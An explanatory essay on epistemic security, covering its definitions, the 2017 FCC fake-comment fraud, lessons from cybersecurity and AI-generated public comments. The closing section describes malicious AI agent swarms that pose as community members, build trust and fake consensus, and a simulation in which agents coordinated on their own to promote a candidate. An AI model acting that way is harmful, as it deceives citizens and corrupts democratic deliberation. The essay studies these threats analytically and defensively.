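# Epistemic security: protecting the processes by which a society forms reliable beliefs

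## What epistemic security means

Epistemic security is a society's ability to avert threats to the processes through which people produce, distribute, acquire and assess reliable information. "Epistemic" comes from *episteme*, a Greek word for knowledge. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, defines the term this way. A democracy that faces a pandemic or a changing climate needs very large numbers of people to act together. *Tackling misinformation during crisis*, a summary by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, whose researchers ran the project, says that collective action becomes less likely when people share no belief about what the crisis is or whether the proposed response would work.

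Suppose a parent believes that a measles vaccine is safe. Production is the work behind the evidence. Researchers ran trials, a regulator examined the results, and doctors kept reporting suspected side effects after approval. Distribution is how the findings spread, through journal articles, a health ministry's leaflet, news reports and a link that a friend forwarded. Acquisition covers what reached this parent, which was probably the leaflet and almost certainly not the journal article. Assessment is the parent's judgement about whether to believe the leaflet, which in practice may depend on whether the nurse who handed it over seems competent and honest.

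The process can fail at any of these stages. A manufacturer might hide bad results, or a platform's ranking system might bury the ministry's page. The parent might never open the letter from the clinic, or might read an accurate leaflet and conclude that the ministry is lying. Only the first of these failures is a problem with the evidence itself. The report's web page has a shorter wording of the 2020 definition that leaves out "acquired", but the word is worth keeping because publishing a finding does not ensure that anyone learns of it.

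### Why protect a process

Epistemic security means protecting the processes by which a society forms reliable beliefs, rather than a list of established facts. A society needs research, reporting and public debate to find out which statements belong on such a list, and defending the list would also protect any errors in it.

The theory of knowledge gives a deeper reason to protect these processes. The philosopher Alvin Goldman developed process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to yield true beliefs. Suppose a regulator judges the safety of vaccines correctly 98 times in 100. A parent who follows its advice will occasionally believe something false, even though the method is sound. A second parent decides by tossing a coin. If the regulator and the coin are both right about today's vaccine, the two parents hold the same true belief, but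 over a hundred vaccines the first will be wrong about twice and the second about fifty times.

A well-known difficulty for reliabilism, which carries over to policy, is that any belief belongs to many processes at once, depending on how broadly one describes them. A parent who believes a drug regulator's notice is both "believing what one reads", which is an unreliable process, and "believing what a drug regulator publishes", which is a much more reliable one. A government that sets out to protect "the media" or "science" has therefore not yet specified a process whose reliability it could measure.

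The parent in the example has also checked almost nothing in person. The philosopher John Hardwig argued that this is the normal condition of knowledge, not a sign of laziness. Scientists themselves accept results from collaborators whose work they could not repeat or even follow. If he is right, telling citizens to do their own research is not enough. They also need warranted trust, which is trust in a source that is in fact reliable and honest on the matter in question. But many facts reach the public only through people with special access, such as police officers, officials with a security clearance and experts. In *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?* (2020), the economist Bruno Strulovici examined whether a society could learn those facts if such people had no ethical motive and could easily manipulate the evidence.

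Some philosophers attribute much of the misinformation crisis to people's bad epistemic character, an approach called vice epistemology that Nguyen describes in *Hostile Epistemology*. If bad character were the main cause, the main remedy would be to improve people's character, and protecting institutions would come second. Character surely plays some part, but even a careful and modest parent depends on trials that other people ran, and those virtues will not help much if the data were faked.

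### Adversaries, blunderers and weak points

Seger and colleagues distinguish two kinds of people who interfere with these processes. Adversaries do so intentionally. CSER describes them as individuals or groups who set out to sow discord by disrupting the production and spread of reliable information. Blunderers do similar damage unintentionally. This distinction resembles the more familiar one between disinformation, which someone spreads in order to deceive, and misinformation, which is false or misleading whatever the intent. But it is broader, because it includes people who interfere without stating anything false. For example, an official who withholds accurate infection figures for two weeks to tidy the spreadsheet is a blunderer.

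*Exploring epistemic security*, a December 2022 article by Elizabeth Seger, describes a case with no adversary. In 2017 two men shouted at each other on an underground platform at Oxford Circus in London, while Christmas shoppers packed the area. The official terrorist threat level was "severe", false reports of gunshots spread quickly on Twitter, and the crowd stampeded. Whether there is an adversary matters for remedies. A penalty for knowingly spreading falsehoods, one of the measures that CSER suggests, would have deterred none of the frightened people who posted about gunfire. CSER also suggests fines for information organisations that skip minimum fact-checking, which would at least apply to careless publishers as well as dishonest ones.

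Damage may also occur without any single person being to blame. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes "epistemic erosion", a gradual decline in a society's ways of forming and verifying knowledge, in which no one AI system does decisive harm but many together do. One proposed mechanism is learned helplessness, in which people find it so hard to tell true from false that they stop trying. The political scientist Allan Dafoe had already made the general point about what he called structural risks in *AI Governance* (2020). The combustion engine, for example, contributed to urban sprawl and climate change, but it is hard to point to an individual whose better behaviour would have prevented either. Erosion of this kind fits the definition of epistemic security, which requires a threat but not a culprit. Anyone who thinks only in terms of adversaries and blunderers is likely to overlook it.

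Seger and colleagues distinguish external threats from internal vulnerabilities, which are features of a society that let interference succeed. Mental shortcuts are the clearest example of a vulnerability. People with little time tend to believe what many others seem to believe, or what those close to them believe, and Seger points out that these habits usually serve them well. A network of automated accounts, which is an external threat, exploits the first habit by making a fringe opinion look popular. Removing either the accounts or the habit would weaken the attack, but nobody knows how to remove the habit, and people would be worse off without it.

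The 2020 project worked through six invented crises, including a global health emergency and a state campaign of fake news, and four themes recurred. The first is that interference has become easier, because modern communications let an adversary or a blunderer reach far more people than before. The second is scarce attention. When information is abundant, each item gets less attention, so essential messages don't reach people and publishers start to trade off accuracy against whatever catches the eye. In the vaccine example, this is mainly a failure of acquisition.

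Insular communities are the third theme. Groups that reject any challenge to their accepted views form quickly online and persist, and a strong group identity widens the distance between them. A parent in such a group may read the ministry's leaflet carefully and still discount it because of who wrote it. The fourth theme is that sources have become harder to judge, as recommendation algorithms and text-generating systems come between the reader and whoever first made the claim. The existence of deepfakes, which are fabricated but realistic video or audio, also gives people a reason to deny authentic recordings. Seger reports that claims of faked video helped to justify a coup in Gabon and to clear a cabinet minister in Malaysia.

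Seger and colleagues warn against treating these faults as separate problems, each with its own fix, because they interact. For instance, publishing more corrections might help people judge sources but also add to the volume of information that makes attention scarce.

### A public good that needs upkeep

Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. Street lighting is the usual example. Much reliable information has both properties, so people supply too little of it.

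Suppose 200 households share a well that is rumoured to be contaminated. A laboratory test costs £150, and the result is worth £5 to each household, or £1,000 to the village. No household will pay £150 for something worth £5 to it, and each can hope that a neighbour will pay and share the result. The test may therefore never happen, although it is worth more than six times its price to the village. The same problem arises whenever the burden of checking outweighs the benefit to any one person but not the combined benefit to everyone. A reader who spends an evening tracing a viral photograph to its source and reports the finding is in the same position as a household that pays for the test.

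Professional researchers face a version of this problem too. *Below the Surface* (Sobkowicz, 2026) notes that replications, in which one team repeats another's study to see whether the result holds, are extremely rare in the social sciences, where differences between settings make them most necessary. Funding agencies push for novelty, and a scientist who confirms someone else's finding helps the whole field but gets little in return, so some researchers have called for funding reserved for replication. The village could solve its problem in much the same way, with a levy of 75 pence per household.

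One person's mistaken beliefs can harm others. A parent who wrongly refuses a vaccine exposes other people's children, and the first person to run in a crowded street puts others in danger. Epistemic security is a societal good in the sense that each person benefits when others are well informed but can do little alone to bring that about.

The label "public good" fits some parts of the system better than others. A newspaper can put its articles behind a paywall, and a private school can turn pupils away. But it is hard to exclude people from the benefits of a country's overall ability to find things out. One parent can rely on a competent drug regulator without making it less useful to the next, and people who never paid for the regulator benefit from it too.

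The philosopher Lisa Herzog calls these shared means "epistemic infrastructures" and argues that they are public goods which democracies need to provide to their citizens, with private suppliers contributing some elements. Her examples are schools that teach how democracy works, media that report even-handedly on politics, and rules that stop social media from endangering democracy. She disagrees both with theorists who defend democracy because the many know more than the few and with those who would give the knowledgeable more power. She thinks the better question is what conditions let a democracy handle knowledge well, and that a country which neglects those conditions becomes vulnerable both to rule by experts and to populism. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) defines epistemic infrastructure more broadly, as the systems, institutions and practices through which societies verify,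 transmit and maintain claims to knowledge. This definition covers laboratories and courts as well as schools.

The comparison with roads and water pipes is apt in two ways. Many activities depend on the same facilities: doctors, insurers, journalists and parents all use the regulator's findings, for purposes that the regulator need not know about. The facilities also decay without upkeep. Sobkowicz applies the engineering concepts of creep and corrosion to this decay, in which a structure under steady load accumulates invisible damage and may then fail suddenly. He argues that science looks healthy by the number of papers it publishes while its capacity for verification weakens, though he adds that the available data cannot settle whether science is approaching such a failure. Inspection is also difficult, he writes, because researchers, universities and funding agencies all have reason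 to record a project as a success. Close to 100% of final grant reports therefore declare success, so they reveal very little about which projects succeeded.

The comparison is weaker when people disagree about what counts as working. When a bridge falls into the river, people of every party agree that it has failed. But half a country may regard the public broadcaster as even-handed while the other half regards it as captured, and they will then disagree about whether it needs repair and whether a given reform is maintenance or sabotage. Herzog's own example depends on the word "even-handedly", which is what the two halves dispute. CSER faces the same difficulty when it recommends amplifying reliable information, and it concedes that doing so means engaging with people's differing views about what makes information true and useful. Agreement on procedures can partly address this problem.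 Opponents who cannot agree on whether a broadcaster's verdicts are fair may still agree that it should publish its corrections and that a regulator should release its data. This is more limited than agreement on the facts, but both sides can check whether the procedures are followed.

### The history of the term

AI governance researchers have used the term since at least October 2018, when Shahar Avin led an Epistemic Security Workshop at CSER in Cambridge. The *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Six Month Report* lists the workshop as the first in a series with the Alan Turing Institute on information campaigns and propaganda, in light of expected advances in machine learning. Two months earlier, the research agenda *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) had discussed related concerns under other headings. It listed scalable persuasion among the technologies that could shift power towards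 states, and suggested that AI filters might either deepen political sorting or help readers avoid news of low credibility.

By September 2020, a month before the Turing report came out, Dafoe was arguing that the loss of agreed facts in democracies could make other risks worse, because countries that deliberate badly would also steer advanced AI badly. He wrote in a note that he believed Avin had coined "this term". The note's place in the essay makes it almost certain that he meant "epistemic security", and the date of the workshop fits.

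Later definitions have a different emphasis. In *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?*, a paper on global catastrophic risks, Seger (2023) argues that societies need increasing epistemic security and defines it as the resilience of social epistemic systems to harmful interference. Her examples include extreme polarisation and the erosion of trust in expertise, as well as hostile influence operations. In *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience*, a report for the think tank Demos, Seger (2026) describes it as a society's collective ability to produce and exchange reliable and trustworthy information. Tech Policy Press' *Why crisis resilience depends on epistemic security* explains the same project to general readers and stresses that epistemic systems are part of everyday life and range from journalism and scientific research to messaging apps.

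These definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same country. A country with no foreign propaganda and little polarisation, but few laboratories and no investigative press, might count as secure on the 2023 definition because nothing is interfering with its epistemic systems. It does badly on the 2026 definition because it produces little reliable information. The 2026 definition captures more of what people care about, but it also makes every shortage of knowledge a security matter, which matters a great deal once governments begin to claim special powers in the name of security. The 2020 definition is narrower and easier to apply, since anyone who uses it has to name a process and a threat to it.

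### Neighbouring terms and attempts at measurement

Information integrity is the term most often confused with epistemic security, partly because international bodies such as the OECD prefer it. It refers to the accuracy and reliability of the information in circulation. *Epistemic security*, a guide from the Global Forum for Media Development (GFMD), distinguishes the quality of content from the stability of the system that produces it. A society can have one without the other. Suppose a government permits only one newspaper, and every article in it this year happens to be accurate. Information integrity is high, but nobody is in a position to catch the first error. A research field that posts rough drafts in public and corrects them within days has lower information integrity but stronger epistemic security, because its errors are caught.

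Cognitive security is mainly a defence term. *Behavioral Outcomes of Human Cognitive Security within an Integrative Modeling Framework* (2026) gives its common military meaning as the protection of human thinking and decision-making from an adversary's manipulation. It then proposes a broader meaning, which is how far people rely on true and constructive information over other information when they form judgements and make decisions. In *The Ethics of Cognitive Security* (2023), Andrew Buzzell uses the term for the state's defence against hostile activity in the information environment, and asks when this use of state power is ethically acceptable. Both the military and the broader meanings concern a person's judgement. Epistemic security includes that judgement, under assessment, but it also covers trials, regulators and newspapers, and it does not presuppose an enemy.

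Two more terms are sometimes confused with epistemic security. *A Framework for Information Disorder* (2025) uses "information disorder" for an unhealthy condition that includes deliberate and accidental falsehood and the structures that spread them, whereas epistemic security is a capacity. "Epistemological security" comes from international relations. *The Epistemological Challenge of Truth Subversion to the Liberal International Order* (2021) defines it as the experience of order and safety that people get from shared understandings of reality. A nation united behind a comforting falsehood could have plenty of that experience while having very little epistemic security.

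Epistemic security has no settled measure. *The synergy between two threats* (2022) simulates individuals who must estimate a feature of their surroundings to survive, and proposes measuring the community's epistemic security by how much they copy information from one another. The proposal has some appeal if Hardwig is right, since a society whose members benefit from taking each other's word is one whose testimony is mostly sound. In a real society, however, people may copy a great deal from untrustworthy sources. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions against treating the quantity of synthetic content as a sufficient measure of harm, and recommends examining how information disorder affects coordination and emergency response.

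*The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) offers the most detailed scheme, with five candidate measures: the share of widely seen media with verifiable provenance, how long a community takes to agree on whether an item is authentic, how much synthetic content changes people's beliefs or behaviour in controlled tests, how much effort it takes to authenticate a claim, and how reliably investigators can trace content to its source. The scheme would detect a good deal of fakery, but it is much weaker on how information is produced, because most of its measures concern whether an item is authentic. It would not flag a genuine, correctly attributed press release about a badly run vaccine trial.

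## Fake comments in a US public consultation, and the comparison with cybersecurity

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications in the United States, proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules. These barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites and from charging companies more for faster delivery. American agencies must generally publish such proposals, invite comments from anyone, and consider the comments they receive. The FCC received more than 22 million, a record. In May 2021, more than three years after the FCC voted for repeal, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, published an investigation that found nearly 18 million of the comments were fake.

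### Who sent the comments

People on both sides submitted fake comments. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reported for the Associated Press that an industry group called Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million fake comments in favour of repeal, or about 50 cents a comment. On the other side, a 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million comments supporting net neutrality. Investigators could not trace another 1.6 million on that side, many of which gave addresses outside the United States. Fake comments against the repeal therefore slightly outnumbered those in favour.

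The student used automated software and invented names, whereas the industry campaign used the names of real people. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), the campaign hired six "lead generators", firms that collect and sell consumers' details, to attract willing commenters with prizes such as gift cards. The firms fabricated the responses instead. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* describes one small advertising firm that claimed its ads had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to take part, but they had persuaded none of them. The firm had copied about 1.4 million names from records stolen and dumped online in 2016, and taken most of the rest from a list it had supplied for a different FCC proceeding a year earlier.

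Three of the lead generators agreed in 2021 to pay $4.4 million and to change how they run such campaigns. In a second round of settlements two years later, LCX, Lead ID and Ifficient agreed to pay $615,000 (Insurance Journal, 2023). The Independent says the money went to New York and other states. The broadband companies paid no penalty. Investigators said that the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs, but found no evidence that the companies had direct knowledge of the fraud. The chain of subcontractors helps explain this. For the 1.4 million stolen names, Broadband for America hired a consultancy, which hired another company, which hired the advertising firm.

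### What anyone could learn from the comments

An official trying to learn from this record what the public thought would have found that the raw totals favoured net neutrality. In *Public Comments In Federal Rulemaking* (2021), a podcast from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, an investigator put the totals at about 13 million comments against repeal and 9 million for it.

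Broadband for America paid a data company, Emprata, to clean up the comment data. According to Next TV's *Survey*, Emprata set aside 7.75 million comments whose email addresses came from a known generator of fake addresses, and 1.72 million from abroad that it could not verify. Of the remainder, 69.9% favoured repeal. The fake addresses match the student's output so closely that the filter almost certainly removed the student's comments, but it could not detect comments filed under real people's stolen names. It left about 8.6 million comments in favour of repeal, and the attorney general later found that lead generators had fabricated more than 8.5 million on that side. The majority that Emprata found therefore probably consisted very largely of forgeries paid for with its own client's money. Emprata did warn that it was very difficult to draw definitive conclusions, because the FCC's system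 did not authenticate commenters.

Ryan Singel, a fellow at Stanford University, used a different filter and got nearly the opposite answer. Vice reports that Singel and a colleague, Jeff Kao, used machine learning to pick out some 800,000 comments whose wording was not copied. Of 1,000 of these read by hand, 99.7% opposed repeal, according to the passage quoted in Techdirt's *99.7% Of Original Comments Opposed FCC Repeal Of Net Neutrality* (2018). Emprata's own count of unique comments also showed a large majority against repeal, with 1.77 million against and 24,000 for.

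The Stanford figure is better evidence than the 69.9%, since copying names in bulk does not produce original prose. But it describes only people who cared enough to write their own comment. Many real people signed form letters, as Singel acknowledged, and the filter discarded their comments along with the forgeries. As a rough check, subtracting the fakes the attorney general found from the raw totals leaves about 3.7 million comments against repeal and half a million for it. The second number is very uncertain, because rounding alone could shift it by hundreds of thousands.

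GAO also surveyed people whose names were on net neutrality comments. Of those who answered, 63% confirmed that they had written the comment, 24% said they had not, and 13% could not remember. GAO reached people through the email addresses on their comments, so the survey was bound to miss most of the student's fake comments, which used invented addresses. This helps explain why the survey suggests a much lower share of fakes than four in five.

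Ajit Pai, the FCC's chairman at the time, thought these counts were irrelevant. In a letter to a member of Congress (FCC, 2018), Pai wrote that the agency does not decide by tallying comments, gives no extra weight to anyone's identity, and had not relied on comments that merely stated support or opposition. The agency considered whether a comment raised a significant legal or policy issue, Pai wrote, and Pai knew of no evidence that false names had affected that.

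The fake comments mattered even if the commissioners ignored them all, though Pai was right about the law and right that volunteered comments were never an opinion poll. Internal documents showed that the campaign aimed to give the chairman "volume and intellectual cover", so the people paying for it expected somebody to look at the volume. Members of Congress, reporters and other citizens had no better record of what the public had told the agency, and someone had to find the substantive comments among 22 million. The consultation gathers arguments and gives a rough indication of support. The arguments may well have survived the fake comments, but nobody could estimate support without first choosing which comments to filter out, and that choice largely determined the result.

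### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Practitioners usually divide information security into three properties: confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Knowledge and Security* (Pucella, 2013), a survey of how security researchers use the logic of knowledge, defines the first two. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can access a piece of data or infer anything about it. Integrity means that only authorised people can alter it. Availability means that people entitled to use the data or the system can do so when they need to.

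The FCC publishes the comments it receives, so it had little to keep confidential, and it lost no secrets. The confidentiality failure happened earlier and elsewhere, when thieves took the records from which the advertising firm later copied 1.4 million names for use in the fraud. Better security at the FCC would not have prevented that theft.

The comments kept their integrity, in Pucella's sense, throughout. The FCC stored and published them as submitted, and no intruder altered any of them. The database accurately preserved even the comments filed in the names of people who had never sent them.

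Availability did fail for a time on 7 May 2017, when the comment system faltered. FCC officials blamed a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker swamps a site with traffic from many machines. The agency's inspector general later rejected this account (Fortune, 2018). The comedian John Oliver had asked television viewers to send comments, and so many did at once that the system could not cope. PC Gamer's *The DDoS attacks reported by the FCC last year didn't actually happen* quotes the inspector general's finding that flaws in the system's design had added to the traffic. Officials had mistaken real citizens for an attack, in a consultation that was also receiving millions of fake comments.

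The three properties are only the short list. Pucella also includes authentication, the ability to establish who someone is or where a piece of data came from. The FCC lacked this, and checking identities would have stopped most of the fraud, but the agency left it out on purpose. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2021) confirms that the law does not require agencies to collect or verify identities, and officials told GAO that probing them would discourage people from commenting. Some agencies accept anonymous comments.

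Authentication would not have made the record representative either. If the lead generators had done the job they were hired for, and 8.5 million real people had clicked "agree" to win a gift card, every comment would have been authentic and every sender would have consented. But an official who took the total as a sign of spontaneous public support would still have been badly misled.

### A democracy as an information system

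In *Common-Knowledge Attacks on Democracy* (2018), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the security technologist Bruce Schneier argue that analysts should treat a whole political community as an information system, with its own attack surfaces and threat models. An attack surface is the set of points at which an attacker could interfere. A threat model describes who might attack, what they want and what they can do. For a consultation, the attack surface includes the web form and the agency's file-upload tool, as well as the reporters who quote comment totals.

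Their theory depends on distinguishing two kinds of political knowledge. Common political knowledge is what nearly everyone in a society accepts about how its politics works, such as how votes are counted. Contested political knowledge is what people disagree about, such as how high taxes should be. Democracies and autocracies both need some of each, but about different things.

In a stable democracy, rival parties contest who will govern after the next election, and this uncertainty is useful because it makes them compete with ideas. The competition works only if people agree on how elections run, who the parties are, what they stand for and roughly how much support they have. In a stable autocracy, everyone knows who is in charge and that this will not change, but the regime keeps people uncertain about how many others oppose it, which groups those opponents might form and who would join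 them.

This explains how the same campaign could strengthen an autocracy and weaken a democracy. Ten thousand automated accounts could, for example, pose as members of several new political movements that quarrel with each other. In an autocracy, a citizen who hates the government would be unable to tell which movement is real, which is a police trap and whether any has a following, so the citizen would stay at home and the regime would be safer. In a democracy, the same accounts would leave voters and politicians unsure whom they are arguing with and what other citizens want. Compromise would be harder if nobody knew whether the other side existed, and losing parties would find it easier to believe that the winners' support was fake.

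*Information Attacks on Democracies* (2018), a shorter essay by Farrell and Schneier, describes the opposite case, in which a regime could not withstand open communication because it turned contested knowledge into common knowledge. Tunisia's government made people profess support in public, so citizens could not see how many others detested it. They found out through Facebook, and once an initial incident had set off a protest, mass demonstrations followed quickly.

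The FCC case fits the theory well. People in a democracy need shared knowledge of how much support each side has, and the fake comments put that in dispute. The case also supports the essay's claim that attacks by insiders are as dangerous as attacks by foreigners, since the main culprits that investigators identified were American firms and a Californian student.

But the theory has a weakness. Its first recommendation is to bolster public confidence in the institutions that sustain democracy, and confidence is only worth having if the institution deserves it. The attorney general's report accurately exposed fraud, but it must also have led many people to doubt public consultations. In Farrell and Schneier's terms, it too turned common knowledge into contested knowledge. The framework can describe how a shared belief became contested, but we can't tell whether someone attacked the belief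 or corrected it without asking whether it was true.

### How the fields compare

Cybersecurity protects computers, networks, and the data and services that depend on them. It overlaps heavily with information security, which also covers paper files. Both differ from epistemic security in every respect compared here.

| | Cybersecurity | Information security | Epistemic security |
|---|---|---|---|
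| What it protects | Computers, networks and services | Information, in any form | The processes by which people produce, distribute, acquire and assess reliable information |
| Who attacks | Criminals, hostile states, vandals | Thieves, spies, dishonest staff | Campaigners, companies, states and lone enthusiasts; much damage comes from blunderers or has no culprit |
| Role of insiders | A limited group with accounts, which an administrator can close | A limited group with access to the records | Every citizen is an insider with a right to take part |
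| How people recognise a breach | The system behaves in a way its owner did not permit | Someone has read, changed or blocked a record without permission | Often only through a long investigation, and people may dispute the finding |
| What a repair is | A software patch, a restored backup | Withdrawn access, a corrected record | Corrections, penalties, better procedures and trust earned back slowly |
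| Who has authority | The system's owner | The data's owner, within privacy law | Regulators, courts, platforms, journalists and readers, each over a part |

The last two lines describe what happened after 2017. The FCC ran the comment system but had no duty to verify anyone's identity. New York could punish companies that broke its laws, but could not reopen a federal decision. When people complained that someone had filed a comment in their name, the FCC invited them to file another statement saying so. GAO could only make recommendations, and it recommended that the FCC describe its comment data better. In 2023 the FCC published a guide that indicates which items in the data it verifies. The guide helps people who analyse the comments, but it would not prevent forged ones.

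### What carries over from cybersecurity

Public consultations could borrow several habits from security engineers, the most basic of which is to write down a threat model before opening a system to the public. In an hour, the FCC might have written one for its form, describing an industry group or activist that wants to appear popular, can buy millions of real names or invent fake ones, and faces no check at submission. The obvious next step would have been to limit automated bulk filing, one of the safeguards the attorney general recommended in 2021.

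Red-teaming, in which people attack a system on purpose to find its faults, also carries over from cybersecurity. In 2026, two independent analysts, Marcum and Haddad, did something close to this with regulations.gov, the website most federal agencies use to collect comments. As they explain in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (2026), commenters who attached a file could claim to represent up to 999,999 people or entities, and the site added that number to the published total. Marcum and Haddad tried this on a Bureau of Land Management proposal, and by the next day the count had gone from 310 to over a million.

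That fault led reporters to cite 500,000 comments on a proposed change to the rules for federal grants, when the true figure was about 164,000. The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on 4 September 2026 and relabelled the count six days later. Marcum and Haddad don't know whether their work prompted the repair. This was as close to an ordinary software patch as epistemic security is likely to get, because everyone could agree that the number was wrong and one agency had the power to fix it.

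A third idea borrowed from cybersecurity is a shared format for describing incidents. Computer security teams describe intrusions using MITRE ATT&CK, a common catalogue of attackers' techniques. The DISARM (Disinformation Analysis and Risk Management) framework is a similar catalogue for influence campaigns. It gives each technique, such as creating fake accounts or flooding a discussion, a name and a code, groups the techniques by campaign stage, and lists countermeasures separately. The European Union's diplomatic service uses it to record foreign operations, so analysts in different countries can compare cases and notice when methods recur.

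Because DISARM describes conduct, an analyst could file the student and the lead generators under much the same codes without taking a view on net neutrality, which is a considerable advantage in a politically divided country. But DISARM assumes an operator with a plan, so it is of little use for analysing the confusion of 7 May 2017, when television viewers generated the traffic and the agency itself falsely reported an attack.

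### What does not carry over

An engineer can restore a hacked server because a backup or a specification records its correct state, but there is no such record of what a society's members ought to believe. Even in the FCC case, where the forgery was blatant, analysts disagreed about what the set of comments would have looked like without it. For a disputed scientific question, there may be no correct belief to restore until the research is done.

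Users' mistakes also weaken computer security, but engineers can often make those mistakes harmless, for example by requiring a second password. Nobody can apply a similar fix to citizens so that they ignore fake comments that appear to come from many people, and most people would be alarmed by a government that tried.

The hardest attacks to deal with consist of true statements. Suppose a country vaccinates five million elderly people, in an age group of which 5% die in an ordinary year. If the vaccine is harmless, about 4,800 of them will still die within a week of the injection. A campaigner could accurately publish their names and dates of death, one every few minutes. A fact-checker would have to pass each post, and a filter that worked like a virus scanner, by recognising malicious items, would find none. The posts mislead people because they omit the comparison with the number who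 would have died anyway.

Digital signatures for photographs, video and audio are a good test of how far the engineering approach can go. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera or editing program computes a hash, a short string that serves as the file's fingerprint, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the file and whether it has changed since. If someone alters one pixel, the fingerprint no longer matches. Editing programs can add a signed entry for each later edit, so viewers can see the file's history.

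In Pucella's terms, a signature provides data authentication and data integrity. It does not provide truth, which is not among the security properties Pucella lists. A news agency's signed photograph of an empty high street is authentic whether the caption reads "six in the morning" or "lunchtime on the first day of the boycott". A signed recording of a minister's speech proves that the minister gave the speech, but not that the figures in it were right.

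Signatures are still useful because they make it harder to pass off a forgery as the BBC's work and help honest photographers defend themselves against accusations of fakery. They let viewers judge whether the signer is trustworthy instead of whether the video is genuine, which is often easier because signers have track records. But signatures could also do some harm if people came to suspect every unsigned file, including a bystander's video of a police beating filmed on an old phone that can't sign its recordings.

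### When "information security" includes what people say

The Russian and Chinese governments use "information security" much more broadly than engineers do, to cover the content that reaches the population as well as networks and databases. Russia's 2016 Information Security Doctrine warns of foreign efforts to erode the traditional spiritual and moral values of Russians, especially the young. China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, sets rules on protecting systems from intrusion and also forbids people to use networks to spread false information that disrupts the economic or social order.

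In 2011 the two countries, with Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, proposed an international code of conduct for information security at the United Nations. States would have pledged to cooperate in curbing information that incites terrorism, secessionism or extremism, or that undermines other countries' political, economic and social stability or their "spiritual and cultural environment". Almost any foreign news report about a protest could fall under the last part. The United States and its allies resisted this language and preferred the term cybersecurity, meaning the protection of systems. They objected that the code would legitimize censorship under international law, even though the main human rights treaty protects the freedom to seek and receive information "regardless of frontiers".

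Farrell and Schneier's theory would predict this disagreement. A regime that survives by keeping its opponents uncertain about their own numbers has good reason to treat open communication as an attack, and Farrell and Schneier remark that Russia sees the American agenda of internet openness "as a knife at their throats". But the Western position has become less consistent since 2011. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the European Union banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik from broadcasting because, it said, their propaganda threatened public order and security. EU diplomats say they look at manipulative behaviour rather than opinions, which is a sensible rule but hard to reconcile with banning a broadcaster.

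Epistemic security is open to the same abuse, because it too extends the word "security" beyond machines. The concept offers some protection because it concerns processes, and a government that suppresses accurate reports damages the process by which people form beliefs, even if the public stays calm. But that protection works only where courts and newspapers are free to point out the damage. Anyone who proposes a measure in the name of epistemic security should therefore have to explain how it would work under a government they distrust.

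### Comments written by machines and support from people who do not exist

By 2025, campaigns no longer needed to copy form letters. That June, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, considered charging fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The board usually receives fewer than half a dozen comments on an agenda item. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by GovTech as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, it received more than 20,000 emails opposing the fees through CiviClick, which advertises itself as an AI-powered advocacy platform. The board rejected the proposal seven to five.

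The evidence is weaker than that headline suggests. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the district's staff contacted about 175 of the senders and only five replied. Two had sent their message, and three knew nothing about it. Five replies are too few to support an estimate for all 20,000 emails, and the district never established that AI had written the messages. CiviClick's chief executive said that they came from outreach to more than half a million people. The board had other reasons to hesitate, including a threat of legal action from the local US attorney and opposition from many people at the meeting. Insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. The margin was two votes, so the emails may have decided the outcome, but this cannot be shown.

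The old filters are certainly less useful now. Singel could treat original wording as a sign of a real person because in 2017 it took a person to write it. A language model can produce 20,000 differently worded letters in an afternoon, each with its own anecdote about a water heater, and a search for duplicates will find none. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator, told the magazine that public comment depends on friction, because the effort of writing shows officials that somebody cares. In February 2026 he introduced a bill that would let public agencies disregard comments generated by AI. An agency would first have to identify them, which the air district could not do even after examining language patterns and metadata. Agencies might also disregard an honest complaint because a resident asked a chatbot to tidy it up.

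Researchers expect that the supporters themselves will be artificial next. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of AI agents that join communities, imitate how their members behave and create a false impression of consensus. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder and Badji, 2026) defines these swarms as coordinated, persistent and adaptive systems of many agents, designed for influence operations. This definition excludes a person who uses AI to write propaganda and a centrally managed set of fake profiles. It would also exclude the California emails, even if AI wrote them entirely.

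The air district's only informative test was to write to the senders and ask whether they had sent the comments. Persistent agents with their own names, mailboxes and months of neighbourly small talk behind them would pass it by writing back to confirm. *Secure and Trustworthy Computing 2.0* (McDaniel and Koushanfar, 2023), a research agenda for the US National Science Foundation, warns of this danger, calling such agents "virtual humans" that build trust over a long time and exploit it later. The agenda lists information manipulation as a research topic alongside hardware and network security, so at least some computer security professionals now consider such cases part of their field.

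Schroeder and Badji say there is no clear evidence yet of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. Rickli and Knappe, in *How AI-era disinformation targets both human and machine cognition*, say the risk is "not hypothetical" and cite a University of Southern California study in which 500 AI agents on a simulated social network coordinated on their own to promote a political candidate. The experiment is good evidence that agents can organise a campaign without step-by-step direction, but it does not show whether the campaign would get past a real platform's defences or real people would mistake the agents for a popular movement.

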